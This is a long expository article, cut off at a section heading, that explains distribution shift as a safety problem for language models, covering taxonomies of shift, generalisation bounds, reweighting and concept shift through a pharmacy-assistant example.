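# Distribution shift as a safety problem for large language models

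## Four ways a language model fails on new inputs

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Instead of writing its rules by hand, developers adjust billions of numbers inside the program until its predictions fit a large set of examples. People then use it on inputs that were not in those examples. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the mix of inputs and right answers on which developers trained or tested a model and the mix that occurs in use. The idea is older than language models and has had many names. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) listed "concept drift", "changing environments" and "fracture points", among others, and recommended replacing them all with "dataset shift".

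Distribution shift matters for safety because much of what anyone knows about a model before release comes from tests, which measure its behaviour only on the inputs they include. A language model can fail on new inputs in four ways. It may have learned too little from its training examples (underfitting) or learned accidental patterns in them (overfitting). Its users may differ from the people its developers had in mind (population shift), or the world may have changed since training (temporal shift). A well-made test can catch underfitting and overfitting, which are defects of learning, but population or temporal shift can cause a model to fail even if it passed every test its developers gave it.

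### What a held-out test measures

Suppose a pharmacy chain sets up an assistant to answer customers' messages. The *distribution* of those messages is the relative frequency of each kind of message paired with each right answer. For example, a certain share of the messages are about opening hours, another share are about headaches, and nearly all are in English. The *training distribution* is the one the training examples come from. If x is an input and y is the right answer, p(x, y) is the frequency of the pair. An open question has many acceptable answers, so it is often convenient to let y be a category of reply, such as "answer", "refuse" or "send to a doctor".

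A loss function L(f(x), y) puts a number on how bad the model's reply f(x) is when the right answer is y. In the simplest version a wrong reply costs 1 and a right one costs 0. *Expected loss* is the average over the whole distribution:

R(f) = E[L(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from p(x, y).

With the 0-or-1 loss, R(f) is the error rate. Nobody can calculate it exactly because nobody has every message that customers might send. Developers instead calculate the average loss over a finite set of examples, which Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) call the empirical risk in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*. This average can stand in for R(f) only if there are enough examples and they are independent draws from the same distribution.

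Training fits a model to its examples, so a good score on them is weak evidence that it will do well on new ones. Developers therefore use a *held-out test*, whose examples come from the same distribution but were kept out of training. The *generalisation gap* is the error on these held-out examples minus the error on the training data.

*Underfitting* is high error even on the training data, because the model or its training is too limited. A pharmacy assistant small enough to run on an old phone might confuse two medicines both in new messages and in messages from its training set. *Overfitting* is low error on the training data with higher error on new data of the same kind. Suppose the developers trained the assistant many times over on only a few hundred sample conversations. By chance, every customer in the sample who wrote "thanks in advance" had a trivial complaint, so the assistant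 learned to reassure anyone who writes that phrase. It handles all the sample messages correctly, but it reassures some of next week's customers when it should not, even though they are similar to the customers in the sample.

*Population shift* is a change in who uses the model, in what language and for what tasks. The chain buys shops in a district where many customers write in Polish and ask about their children, but the assistant learned almost entirely from adults writing in English about themselves. *Temporal shift* is a change in the inputs, the facts or the right answers after developers collected the training data. The medicines regulator lowers the maximum dose of a painkiller in March, and an assistant whose training ended in January keeps recommending the old maximum.

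A developer who could see the error rate at three points would find the following pattern.

| Failure | On training data | On a held-out test | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underfitting | high | high | high |
| Overfitting | low | high | high |
| Population shift | low | low | possibly high |
| Temporal shift | low | low | possibly high |

Enlarging the held-out test set does not help when the users or the date change, because the added examples also come from the old distribution.

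### Causes of shift and forms of shift

A second way to sort shifts is by which part of the distribution changes. The joint frequency of an input x and an answer y is p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x), where p(x) is how often x occurs and p(y | x) is how often y is the right answer to it. The distribution in training and testing is p₀, and the distribution in use is p₁.

- *Covariate shift*: p₀(x) ≠ p₁(x), while p₀(y | x) = p₁(y | x). The inputs change, but the right answer to each input does not.
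- *Label shift*: p₀(y) ≠ p₁(y), while p₀(x | y) = p₁(x | y). The right answers occur in new proportions, while the inputs that go with each answer look as they did before.
- *Concept shift*: p₀(y | x) ≠ p₁(y | x). The right answer to the same input changes.

Papers differ in what they mean by "label shift". *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, uses the term in the sense given here. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of several hundred language-processing papers, uses it for what most others call concept shift.

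Moreno-Torres and colleagues point out that biased sampling and the passage of time can cause a shift in this technical sense but are not themselves shifts. The terms "population shift" and "temporal shift" also name causes, and either cause can produce any of the three forms. Over time, a new medicine comes on sale and customers start asking about it (covariate shift), winter brings more messages whose right answer is "see a doctor" (label shift), or the regulator lowers a dose (concept shift). A change of customers can have the same effects. The new customers may write in Polish (covariate shift), more of them may be seriously ill (label shift), or they may live in a country that requires a prescription for a medicine sold without one in the original customers' country, which changes the right answer to "Can I just buy this?" (concept shift).

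These forms of shift also occur together. *Drift Happens* (2026) treats the three as complementary ways that data can change over time. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026), which follows a yes-or-no prediction task through yearly data from 2010 to 2018, does not assume which of them is present. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside the case where p(x) and p(y | x) both change because they considered it rarer than the others and too hard to solve. That judgement does not carry over well to language models. When the task is to predict the next word, the right answer is part of the text, and *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* notes that a change in the text can therefore change both p(x) and p(y | x) at once.

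Whether something counts as concept shift also depends on what the input includes. The same review gives the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. If the input also names the product, there are two different inputs, each with a stable answer, and the concept shift becomes a covariate shift. A pharmacy could attach the customer's country to every message for the same reason. Attaching the date does less, because a model whose training ended in January has had no chance to learn what the right dose is in March.

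### One model, several training distributions

The discussion so far has assumed a single training set, but a language model has several. In *pre-training*, developers train it to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) on a very large body of text. In *post-training*, they train it on further, usually much narrower, sets of examples so that it follows instructions, refuses harmful requests and carries out tasks. *Deployment* is the period in which people use the trained model. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* defines separate distributions for pre-training, later training and testing, and allows for a shift between any of them.

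Whether an input is outside the training distribution depends on which training distribution is meant. For example, a request for help with a poison might be written in a regional dialect. Pre-training may have included plenty of text in that dialect, so the model can read the request easily and reply fluently, but the examples that taught it to refuse may have included none. The request would then be within the pre-training distribution but outside the safety-training distribution. The model may still decline if what it learned about refusing in standard English carries over to the dialect, but that has to be tested.

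New inputs can also differ from the training data in format. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes models whose safety training consisted mainly of multiple-choice questions. Such a model may learn to associate safety with a style of answer, and then give unsafe answers to open-ended questions on the same subjects.

Researchers often cannot tell how large such gaps are because developers seldom publish their training data, and many published tests assume a shift that nobody has checked. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) avoids this problem by taking both the training prompts and the later prompts from real requests to a deployed model. It measures how much the later users' prompts differ from those used in instruction training, across 192 settings that vary by time, place and user group,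 and classifies the change as covariate shift.

Developers could also keep training on the most recent requests, but *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) constructs a case in which this is not enough. Every prompt carries a year label, and the experimenters define three patterns of behaviour, in which the model answers questions labelled up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 respectively and refuses any labelled later. Training then moves from mostly 2024 prompts to mostly 2025 and then mostly 2026. All three patterns refuse in 2027, so good behaviour in each year of training does not ensure good behaviour in the next. Because the experimenters chose the labels and the refusals, the experiment shows that this failure can happen, but not how often it does.

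### When a shift is a safety matter

Most failures under shift are only annoying. If the pharmacy's assistant answers a Polish message with gibberish, the customer immediately sees that something is wrong and calls the shop. A shift becomes a safety problem when the failure is harmful and the user has no sign of it, for example, when the assistant replies in good Polish, in its usual confident tone, but gives an adult's dose for a child.

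Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) gave an early statement of this problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which listed robustness to distributional change among five research problems about accidents in machine learning. They wanted a model that meets a new distribution to often perform well, and to recognise when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. Some of them had seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings do very poorly on noisy ones while reporting high confidence in the wrong transcriptions. They worried about a medical classifier so confident in a wrong diagnosis that no human looks at the case, and about a language model that produces offensive text while fully confident that the text is fine. They added that safety checks that are themselves trained models can fail silently for the same reason. This applies to a *safety classifier*,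 a separate model that marks inputs or outputs as harmful or harmless. If a request in an unfamiliar dialect gets past the assistant's training, it may also get past the classifier.

Many remedies for distribution shift assume that only the inputs have changed. Amodei and colleagues called this covariate-shift assumption very strong and "untestable", and considered its untestability the greater danger because it can lead to silent failures. Developers have plenty of examples with known right answers at training time but few or none from use. They can tell from a log of incoming messages whether the distribution of inputs, p(x), has changed, but not whether the right answer to a given input has.

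A monitor that has access only to the inputs x cannot detect a change confined to y given x. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) demonstrates this with models that make predictions from tables of data. It shuffled which class each label stood for and left the inputs alone. Accuracy collapsed, while the output of a detector that monitored the inputs stayed at its no-shift level. On one dataset the detector did react, but only because the relabelling procedure had also slightly changed the inputs. These were not language models, though the reasoning does not depend on the kind of model.

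The pharmacy could directly test whether the right answers have changed by having its pharmacists grade a random sample of live replies each week. This takes expert time and finds errors only after customers have read them, and a modest sample will usually miss a failure that happens once in several thousand messages.

Writers differ on how much "safety" covers. Liu and colleagues include security, fairness, trustworthiness and what they call AI democracy, meaning wider access to AI research. On their account, a method for discarding redundant training data bears on safety because cheaper training lets more researchers examine advanced systems. This is very different from harm without warning, so a claim that some technique for handling shift "improves safety" is unclear unless the writer specifies which sense is meant. Their survey also precisely describes a very common case, which they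 call group selection bias, where the same groups of people appear in training and in use, the right answers stay the same, and only the proportions of the groups change.

### The same model with different users

A small calculation shows what a change of proportions can do. Suppose that group A supplies 99% of the messages in the test data and gets an unsafe reply 0.05% of the time, while group B supplies 1% and gets one 5% of the time. The overall rate is

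0.99 × 0.05% + 0.01 × 5% = 0.0995%,

or about 0.1%. One unsafe reply in a thousand may look acceptable, and a developer might release the model on that figure. Group B then grows to 20% of users:

0.80 × 0.05% + 0.20 × 5% = 1.04%.

The rate of unsafe replies has risen more than tenfold, even though the model has not changed and treats neither group worse than before. Overfitting is not the cause either, because a fresh held-out test with the old 99-to-1 mix would again give a rate of about 0.1%, which is correct for that distribution.

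Such a difference between groups can easily arise because ordinary training minimises an average over all examples, and as Liu and colleagues note, the larger groups dominate that average. The test has the same weakness. Of 10,000 test messages, about 100 come from group B and produce about five unsafe replies, while group A's 9,900 messages produce about five more. The total of ten failures doesn't show that a message from group B is about a hundred times as likely to get an unsafe reply.

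If the developer has recorded the results for each group separately, they can calculate the new failure rate without running a new test. The calculation uses the *density ratio*, which is an input's frequency in use divided by its frequency in the test data. For group B it is 0.20 / 0.01 = 20, and for group A it is 0.80 / 0.99, or about 0.81. Multiplying each failure in the test by its group's ratio and averaging over all the test messages gives a failure rate of 1.04%. Amodei and colleagues describe this reweighting as one response to covariate shift and warn that the estimate becomes very unstable when the two distributions differ greatly. In this example, nearly all of the 1.04% comes from five failed replies to group B, each counted twenty times, so a test that happened to catch two or nine such failures would have given a very different estimate. If the test had included nobody from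 group B, there would have been no results for that group to reweight.

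## What theory promises about new data, and where the promises stop

Most results in learning theory apply to new inputs from the same distribution as the training data. For that case, they explain fairly well why large language models overfit so little in pre-training. If the model is used on a different distribution, a developer can still calculate an upper bound on the error, but only by measuring how much the two distributions differ, and part of that difference may not show in the inputs.

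### The parts of the loss on new text

In pre-training, the loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model predicted for it, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. An average loss of L nats corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among e^L equally likely tokens, so a loss of 2 nats corresponds to a choice among about seven.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, split the expected loss on new text from the training distribution into three parts:

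test loss = irreducible error + approximation gap + generalisation gap.

The irreducible error is the loss that would remain even if a model assigned every continuation its true probability, because most sentences can continue in more than one way. The approximation gap is the model's loss on its training data minus the irreducible error. An underfitted model has a large approximation gap, and an overfitted one has a large generalisation gap.

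A *scaling law* is a formula for how the loss falls as developers enlarge the model and its training data. The best-known one comes from experiments that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 together with a language model called Chinchilla:

R(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible error, A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. Researchers estimate E, A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to many training runs. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted it to the 245 combinations of N and D in the Chinchilla data and obtained E = 1.8172, A = 477.82, α = 0.3473, B = 2143.62 and β = 0.3672. These constants give the following losses, in nats per token, for two model sizes, each trained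 on twenty tokens per parameter.

| Term | 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| A/N^α | 0.358 | 0.082 |
| B/D^β | 0.354 | 0.074 |
| Total | 2.529 | 1.973 |

Making both the model and the data seventy times larger cuts the reducible part of the loss from 0.71 to 0.16 nats. The smaller model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among twelve or thirteen equally likely tokens, and the larger model's are about as uncertain as a choice among seven. Further scaling would not bring that number below six.

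The last two terms of the formula do not correspond one to one with the approximation gap and the generalisation gap. A model that goes through its data only once stops training when the data run out, so B/D^β includes the extra loss from limited training as well as any from overfitting. Finzi and colleagues speculate that the generalisation gap may be contained in this term.

The constants are also less certain than the four digits used to report them would imply. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, a neural network and a kernel regression both fitted the Chinchilla data better than the formula did, and separate fits for each model size gave values of β from about 0.3 to 0.6. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) added a constant to every parameter count or subtracted one. A similar difference arises when one researcher counts the parameters that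 encode the vocabulary and another doesn't. The fitted α moved from 0.199 to 0.481, while β showed no systematic change.

The constants belong to one body of text, which matters more for distribution shift. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) collects published estimates of the exponent a, which describes how fast the best model size grows with computing power. Using the same method throughout, DeepSeek obtained 0.450 on an early version of its own web data, 0.524 on a later version and 0.578 on a public web collection. Estimates for DNA sequences run from 0.388 to 0.552, depending on the architecture. A developer can use the law to predict how a larger model will do on more text of the same kind, but the law has no term for a change in the text. With only a predicted loss of 1.97 on web pages, the developer can't calculate the same model's loss on messages from Polish parents to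 a pharmacy.

### Why a single pass avoids overfitting

Large models have enough parameters to memorise a lot of accidental detail, so the small generalisation gap in pre-training needs an explanation. Aitchison (2024), in *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes*, derives one from the fact that developers often have enough text to use each example only once.

Let Q_w(y | x) be the probability that a model with parameters w gives to the token y after the text x. The test loss is

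L(w) = −E[log Q_w(y | x)], with (x, y) drawn from the true distribution P.

At step t the training program takes m new examples and calculates their average loss under the current parameters w_t:

L̃(w_t) = −(1/m) Σ log Q_{w_t}(y_i | x_i).

The parameters w_t depend on earlier examples but not on these. If the new examples are independent draws from P, each term of the sum has the expected value L(w_t), and therefore

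E[L̃(w_t) | w_t] = L(w_t), and E[∇L̃(w_t) | w_t] = ∇L(w_t).

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest. Training moves the parameters a small step the opposite way. The equation on the right means that, during a single pass over the training data, each step is a noisy but unbiased step towards lower test loss, even though the developer never calculates it.

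When training repeats an example, the parameters have already moved to fit it, so they are no longer independent of it. The model's loss on the example is on average lower than on a new one, and the gradient is a biased estimate of the gradient on new data. With enough repetition, the model with the lowest possible training loss is one that puts all its probability on the recorded answer to each training input, whatever it does on other inputs. If the pharmacy assistant saw each conversation only once, later conversations with customers who had serious complaints would correct its false lesson about "thanks in advance". If it instead goes through the same few hundred conversations forty times, the same coincidence pushes the parameters in the same direction on every pass.

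Komatsuzaki (2019) had already made the point less formally in *One Epoch Is All You Need*, at a time when developers trained models such as BERT for 40 epochs, or passes through the data. Komatsuzaki noted that when a model sees its data only once, the average training loss over the last few batches roughly equals the test loss, so a separate held-out set is hardly needed to track progress.

The argument requires sufficiently small steps, and even then training finds only a local optimum of the test loss. A model that was overfitted before the single pass may still be overfitted afterwards if the pass is short. The result also concerns the direction of each step, and does not imply that the finished model's generalisation gap is exactly zero. The final parameters depend on all the training text, so the model may still do somewhat better on a page it has read than on a new one.

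Repetition is common outside pre-training. For example, a developer may train a model several times on the same small set of refusal examples, and experiments have measured the resulting overfitting. Even when every condition holds, P is the distribution that supplied the training text, so training on text collected up to January efficiently moves the model towards answers that were current in January.

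### A bound on the generalisation gap

Aitchison's argument gives a direction and no number. A *generalisation bound* is an upper limit on the generalisation gap that holds with a stated probability. A textbook version, which Finzi and colleagues take as their starting point, holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of m independent training examples:

gap ≤ Δ √[(log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)) / 2m].

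Here Δ is the range of possible losses, and P(h) is the weight the researcher gave model h before seeing the data. With suitable weights, log(1/P(h)) is roughly the length of the model's compressed description. A model with a short description can store few accidental details of its training sample.

This version works poorly for language models. The words in a document depend on one another, so m has to be the number of documents, and modern models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. Earlier researchers could get an informative bound only by compressing the model more than a hundredfold, which ruined the model.

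Finzi and colleagues count tokens instead. At each position in the training text they keep the preceding text as it is and consider what would happen if the next token were a fresh draw from the true distribution. The expected loss over these fresh draws, minus the actual training loss, is the *token-wise generalisation gap*. Their bound applies to a version of the model whose parameters they have rounded, or *quantised*, to b bits each. Its expected loss exceeds the original model's training loss by at most

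C log V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantisation gap, with C ≈ (N/D) × b × log 2.

V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Three properties of the model determine the size of the bound:

- *Parameters per token*, N/D, sets C, which is the amount of information the rounded model can hold for each training token. The exponents α and β are about equal, so a developer who divides a computing budget in the best way keeps N/D roughly constant at 1/20 as models grow.
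- *Loss variance* enters through Σ, which measures how much the loss varies from token to token around the model's own expectation. The less it varies, the closer an average over the training tokens is to the true average.
- The *quantisation gap* is the rise in training loss that rounding causes. If rounding to a few bits does little harm, a short description contains nearly everything the model has learned.

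The remaining term, √(2C), arises because the proof mixes in a small probability for every token. Without this step, a model that gave a token zero probability would have infinite loss if that token appeared.

For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, log V is about 11. With b = 3 and N/D = 1/20, C is about 1/9. Finzi and colleagues take Σ and the quantisation gap to be about 0.1 each, and the sum is then

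11/9 + 1/30 + 1.4/3 + 1/10 ≈ 1.8 nats per token.

The training loss is about 2 nats, which means the model is as uncertain about its training text as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. The bound therefore guarantees an expected loss below about 3.8 nats, equivalent to a choice among 45 tokens. Random guessing would give a loss of 11 nats, so the bound is informative, but it is far too loose to predict the actual loss.

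The bound is mainly useful for showing a trend. Finzi and colleagues evaluated it on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, whose training text is public. They rounded the parameters to 4 bits and left out the largest model because it no longer worked after rounding. The loss variance and the quantisation gap both fell as the models grew, but these are the small terms. The two large terms, C log V and √(2C), do not shrink with scale when the number of bits is fixed.

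They therefore added a second estimate of how much information a model holds, based on how far its loss falls during training. If the scaling law holds, this information grows more slowly than the data D, roughly as D^(1−β), so the information per token shrinks and the bound shrinks with it. For the Pythia models, this second version of the bound is looser than the first, and extrapolation suggests it would become tighter only at around 20 to 30 billion parameters. It also assumes the scaling law, so it does not explain why the law holds.

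The bound's largest restriction is that it treats only the next token as new, while the text before it always comes from the training data. If a training document contains the words "The maximum daily dose for an adult is", the bound covers other words that might have followed them in that document. Deployment consists almost entirely of new contexts, such as a mother's message about her feverish two-year-old that resembles nothing in the training data, and the bound does not cover these. Finzi and colleagues say that good prediction in the training contexts should intuitively carry over to full new sequences, but that this step still needs to be understood.

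Bounds of the same family can be tight when training has changed a model very little. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) studies safety classifiers made by slightly adjusting an existing model. For one classifier with 8 billion parameters, the smallest adjustment described in the paper takes 80 bits. If such a classifier misclassified 10% of 10,000 labelled examples, the paper's formula would put its true error rate below about 14%, with 95% confidence. The examples can be the ones used to train the adjustment, provided that they were not used to build the original model.

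That guarantee covers whole prompts and responses, including new ones, but only if they come from the same distribution as the labelled examples. Lamb and colleagues list what must stay the same between certification and use: the parameters of the model whose outputs the classifier checks, its method of choosing words, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the distribution of users' prompts. If a change in any of these alters the distribution of prompts and responses, the developer must recalculate the certificate. For example, a pharmacy that rewrites its assistant's system prompt can no longer rely on its earlier certificate.

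Other results cover some new inputs by assuming that their parts are familiar. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) considers tasks that are new as a whole but consist of T reasoning steps, each from a distribution that the model has trained on, such as a long calculation made of ordinary additions. Bounding each step separately gives a bound on the gap that grows in proportion to T. Treating all the steps as examples for one shared predictor reduces this growth to √T. If the individual steps also change, the main result no longer applies and a separate analysis is needed.

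### Limits on the error when the distribution changes

Let P now be the distribution of the test data and Q the distribution in use. Write z for a message together with its right answer, p(z) and q(z) for its frequency under each distribution, and ℓ(z) for the model's loss on it, which lies between 0 and 1. The difference between the two expected losses is

R_Q − R_P = Σ [q(z) − p(z)] ℓ(z).

Wherever q(z) is smaller than p(z), the term is zero or negative. Everywhere else it is at most q(z) − p(z), because the loss is at most 1. Adding up only these differences gives the *total-variation distance* between the distributions, TV(P, Q), and so

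R_Q ≤ R_P + TV(P, Q).

The second bound uses the density ratio w(z) = q(z)/p(z). Multiplying and dividing by p(z) gives

R_Q = Σ p(z) w(z) ℓ(z) ≤ w_max × R_P,

where w_max is the largest density ratio of any input.

In the earlier two-group example, group B grows from 1% to 20% of messages, and the overall rate of unsafe replies in the test is 0.0995%. If the messages within each group stay the same, the total-variation distance is 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19, and the first bound is 0.0995% + 19%, or about 19%. The largest density ratio is 20, so the second bound is 20 × 0.0995%, or about 2%. The true rate after the shift is 1.04%.

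The total-variation bound is so high because it allows for an unsafe reply to every additional message from group B. The density-ratio bound assumes only that all the failures in the test came from group B, which would be correct if group A had never had one. For these two groups, both bounds are 20% when the test error is 1%. The density-ratio bound is lower when the test error is below 1%, and the total-variation bound is lower when it is above 1%. At a test error of 5%, the density-ratio bound is 100% and therefore useless, while the total-variation bound is 24%. Harmful failures are usually much rarer than 1% in a model that a developer is about to release, so the density ratio is often the better tool for safety.

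Both calculations need the frequencies p(z) and q(z), which are hard to obtain for text. Almost any message longer than a few words is unique, so even two weeks of questions from the same customers would have hardly any identical messages in common. Developers have to sort messages into groups first, and the calculation is correct only if each group has the same mix of messages as before. If the new customers in group B ask about infants and the old ones asked about teenagers, a ratio of 20 for the whole group is wrong for both.

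If an input never occurred in the test data, p(z) = 0, so the density ratio is infinite and the second bound gives no information. The first bound still holds, but it counts every such input as a failure. If 5% of messages in use come from a group that was absent from the test, the first bound rises from 0.1% to 5.1%, and no further analysis of the test results can lower it. Lowering it would require examples from the new group or an assumption that connects that group to the old ones.

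### When the right answer changes

The bounds above remain true under concept shift, because z includes the right answer. The difficulty is that a developer usually sees only the inputs. The density ratio has two factors,

q(x, y)/p(x, y) = [q(x)/p(x)] × [q(y | x)/p(y | x)],

and the covariate-shift assumption sets the second factor to 1. When the regulator lowers a dose, customers may go on asking exactly the same questions, so the first factor is 1 as well. The new answer, however, never occurred as a right answer in the old data, and its true density ratio is infinite.

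*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) gives the change of answers a term of its own. For tasks with two possible answers, with S for the old distribution and T for the new one,

error on T ≤ error on S + distance between the inputs + average difference between the right answers.

A developer can estimate the distance between the old and new inputs by training a program to tell old messages from new ones, which is harder when the distance is small. The last term is the average difference between the old and new right answers, calculated over either the old or the new inputs, whichever gives the smaller average. If 2% of messages ask about the painkiller's maximum dose, and the regulator's decision reverses the right answer to all of them, the bound rises from 0.1% to 2.1% even though the inputs stay the same.

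*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a similar bound and notes that estimating its final term usually takes some labelled examples from the new distribution. That term is the lowest combined error that any one model could reach on both the old and new distributions. When it is large, no method that trains only on the old data can be expected to find a good model for the new data.

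One popular remedy for shift trains the model to represent old and new inputs similarly, which can make matters worse. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) reports a lower limit on the error of such methods when the proportions of right answers differ between old and new data. Suppose "see a doctor" is the right answer to 10% of messages in summer and 40% in winter. If the model's internal representations have the same distribution in both seasons, it must give that answer equally often in both, and its summer and winter error rates must add up to at least 30%.

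More training data does not necessarily help either. Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2024), in *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, analyse a model simple enough to solve exactly. In the training data, the answer is a weighted sum of many input features plus noise, y = β·x + noise, and the model has to estimate the weights β. When the model is used, the correct weights have changed to β̃. The paper describes this change by the ratio of the two vectors' lengths, κ = |β̃|/|β|, and the angle between them, θ.

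With no training data, the model sets all its weights to zero and always predicts zero. Its squared error in use is then κ²‖β‖². With unlimited data it learns the old weights β perfectly, and its error is

‖β − β̃‖² = (1 − 2κ cos θ + κ²)‖β‖².

The error with unlimited data is smaller than the error with no data only if κ cos θ > 1/2. If the weights keep their direction but shrink to 40% of their old length, the error is 0.16‖β‖² with no data and 0.36‖β‖² with unlimited data, so the untrained model is better. If the weights keep their length but change direction, unlimited data gives the smaller error only when the angle is less than 60 degrees. The amount of noise affects how fast the error changes with more data, but it doesn't change these thresholds.

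These results assume *ridge regression*, a standard method that penalises large weights, with the penalty set to the best value for the old distribution. They also assume features with a bell-shaped distribution and equal variance, no change in the inputs, and very large numbers of both features and examples. If the variances are unequal, more data can reduce the error at first and increase it later. This can happen when the weights change for features that vary little, because those features take more data to learn.

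Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small, eight-layer transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to read numerical examples of a linear rule and predict the next value. They then changed the rule for the final question only. More examples in the input reduced the error when the change was weak and increased it when the change was strong, which closely matched the theory. In another test, they trained standard classifiers on images of handwritten digits and clothing, then scrambled some components of the test images so that those components no longer carried information about the label. When few informative components were left, classifiers trained on more images were less accurate.

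These results show that under concept shift, more data of the old kind can make even a well-tuned model worse, contrary to the usual expectation that it can only help. They do not show that large language models get worse with more data in general. In the pharmacy example, an assistant that had never learned the old dose and told customers to ask the pharmacist would be roughly like the model that always predicts zero. In March, it would do better than an assistant that had learned the old dose thoroughly.

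### Variables missing from the text

Sometimes the right answers seem to change between testing and use only because the text omits a relevant fact. Suppose customers ask for the maximum dose of a syrup without saying who will take it. In the test data, 5% of them are asking for a child, and in use 30% are. The assistant always gives the adult dose, so its error rate on these questions rises from 5% to 30%. Because the messages are identical in both settings, every density ratio calculated from the text is 1, and reweighting the test results still gives an estimated error rate of 5%.

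Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, analyse this kind of error. Let X be the text and Z everything relevant outside it, such as the patient's age. If α(X, Z) is the density ratio for text and outside variables together, then

expected loss in use = E_P[α(X, Z) × loss].

This identity requires the average loss for given X and Z to be the same in both distributions, which is covariate shift with all the relevant variables included. It also requires *overlap*, meaning that every combination of X and Z that occurs in use can also occur in the test data. Neither condition is unusual, but nobody can apply the identity as it stands because Z is unknown. Part of each message's meaning is also lost, because a program that estimates density ratios works with a numerical summary of the message.

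Lin and colleagues limit the resulting error with a product of five factors:

|estimated loss − true loss| ≤ ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν.

The data determine only σ and ν. σ is the typical error in predicting the model's loss from the observed features, and ν grows with the difference between the observed features in the two distributions. C_Y measures how much better one could predict the loss if the omitted variables were known, C_D measures how much they would add to the density ratio, and ρ measures how closely these two effects are correlated. An omitted variable does damage only if it affects the model's failures and differs between the two distributions. Omitting customers' eye colour, for example, does no damage even if it differs greatly between two towns, because it doesn't affect any dose.

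In the syrup example, σ is 0.218, C_D is 1.147, and ν, C_Y and ρ are all 1. Their product is 0.25, which equals the estimate's error of 25 percentage points. We can calculate this only because the example gives the patients' ages. In practice, a developer cannot calculate C_Y, C_D and ρ from the data and has to choose plausible values, for instance by hiding some known features and seeing how much difference they make.

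Lin and colleagues tried the method on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with competition mathematics problems. Their test data were the established MATH set, which they expected the model to have seen in training, and their new data were two altered versions of its problems. One version changed surface details such as the numbers, and the other changed the reasoning needed to solve the problems. They combined reweighting with a model that predicted the loss, a standard method that gives the right result if either component is correct. The estimates were too optimistic for both versions, more so for the one with changed reasoning.

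Allowing for strong enough omitted variables brought the estimate down to the true performance. However, the researchers found the necessary strength by comparing with results they already had, which a developer facing an unlabelled population lacks. In other experiments, they trained models to do well under the worst case the bound permits. Performance on the new distribution improved when they assumed moderately strong omitted variables but worsened when they assumed very strong ones. The best setting was about 0.8 for a task on the emotional tone of sentences and about 0.06 for detecting hate speech on a different website, so a value that suits one shift may be far too cautious for another.

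### Rules that the data cannot tell apart

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that models will keep some wrong rules at any scale. They divide the gap between a trained model's loss and that of the best possible predictor into three errors. Approximation error arises because the model can represent only some functions, optimisation error because training stops short of the best parameters, and estimation error because the model is trained on a finite sample rather than the true distribution. They consider estimation error the most consequential because it changes what the model is learning to do.

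Many rules give the right answers on any finite set of examples, and most of them give wrong answers on other inputs. If every insect in the training photographs sits on a leaf, the rules "there is an insect" and "there is foliage" fit equally well. They give different answers only when a photograph shows one without the other, such as an insect on a tablecloth. Maier and colleagues conclude that some inputs will continue to expose wrong rules even as models and datasets grow.

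This is an argument from general considerations rather than a theorem, and a small calculation shows where it is strong. Take two rules that disagree on a fraction ε of inputs. The probability that n independent examples include none of those inputs is

(1 − ε)^n ≈ e^(−εn).

If two rules disagree on one input in a million, a million training examples have a 37% chance of failing to separate them, and ten million have about a 0.005% chance. More training data therefore steadily eliminates rules that are wrong within the training distribution, starting with those that fail most often. But if two rules disagree only on inputs absent from that distribution, no number of training examples can separate them.

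Which of the surviving rules a model adopts then depends on the biases of its architecture and training method. Maier and colleagues note that neural networks favour simple rules, which sometimes leads them to shortcuts such as the foliage and sometimes to general mechanisms that work well on new inputs. Their argument implies that some wrong rules probably survive, but gives no estimate of how many do or how often users will encounter them.

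## Training experiments on when overfitting returns

Pre-training produces little overfitting as long as developers have enough fresh text to use each example only once or a few times. When researchers test this explanation by limiting the fresh text, overfitting returns. Developers may soon face the same shortage outside the laboratory. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the text on the web grows by about 3% a year, while the computing power used for pre-training grows fourfold each year. In post-training, where data sets are small, developers already reuse examples many times.

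### Repeating the pre-training text

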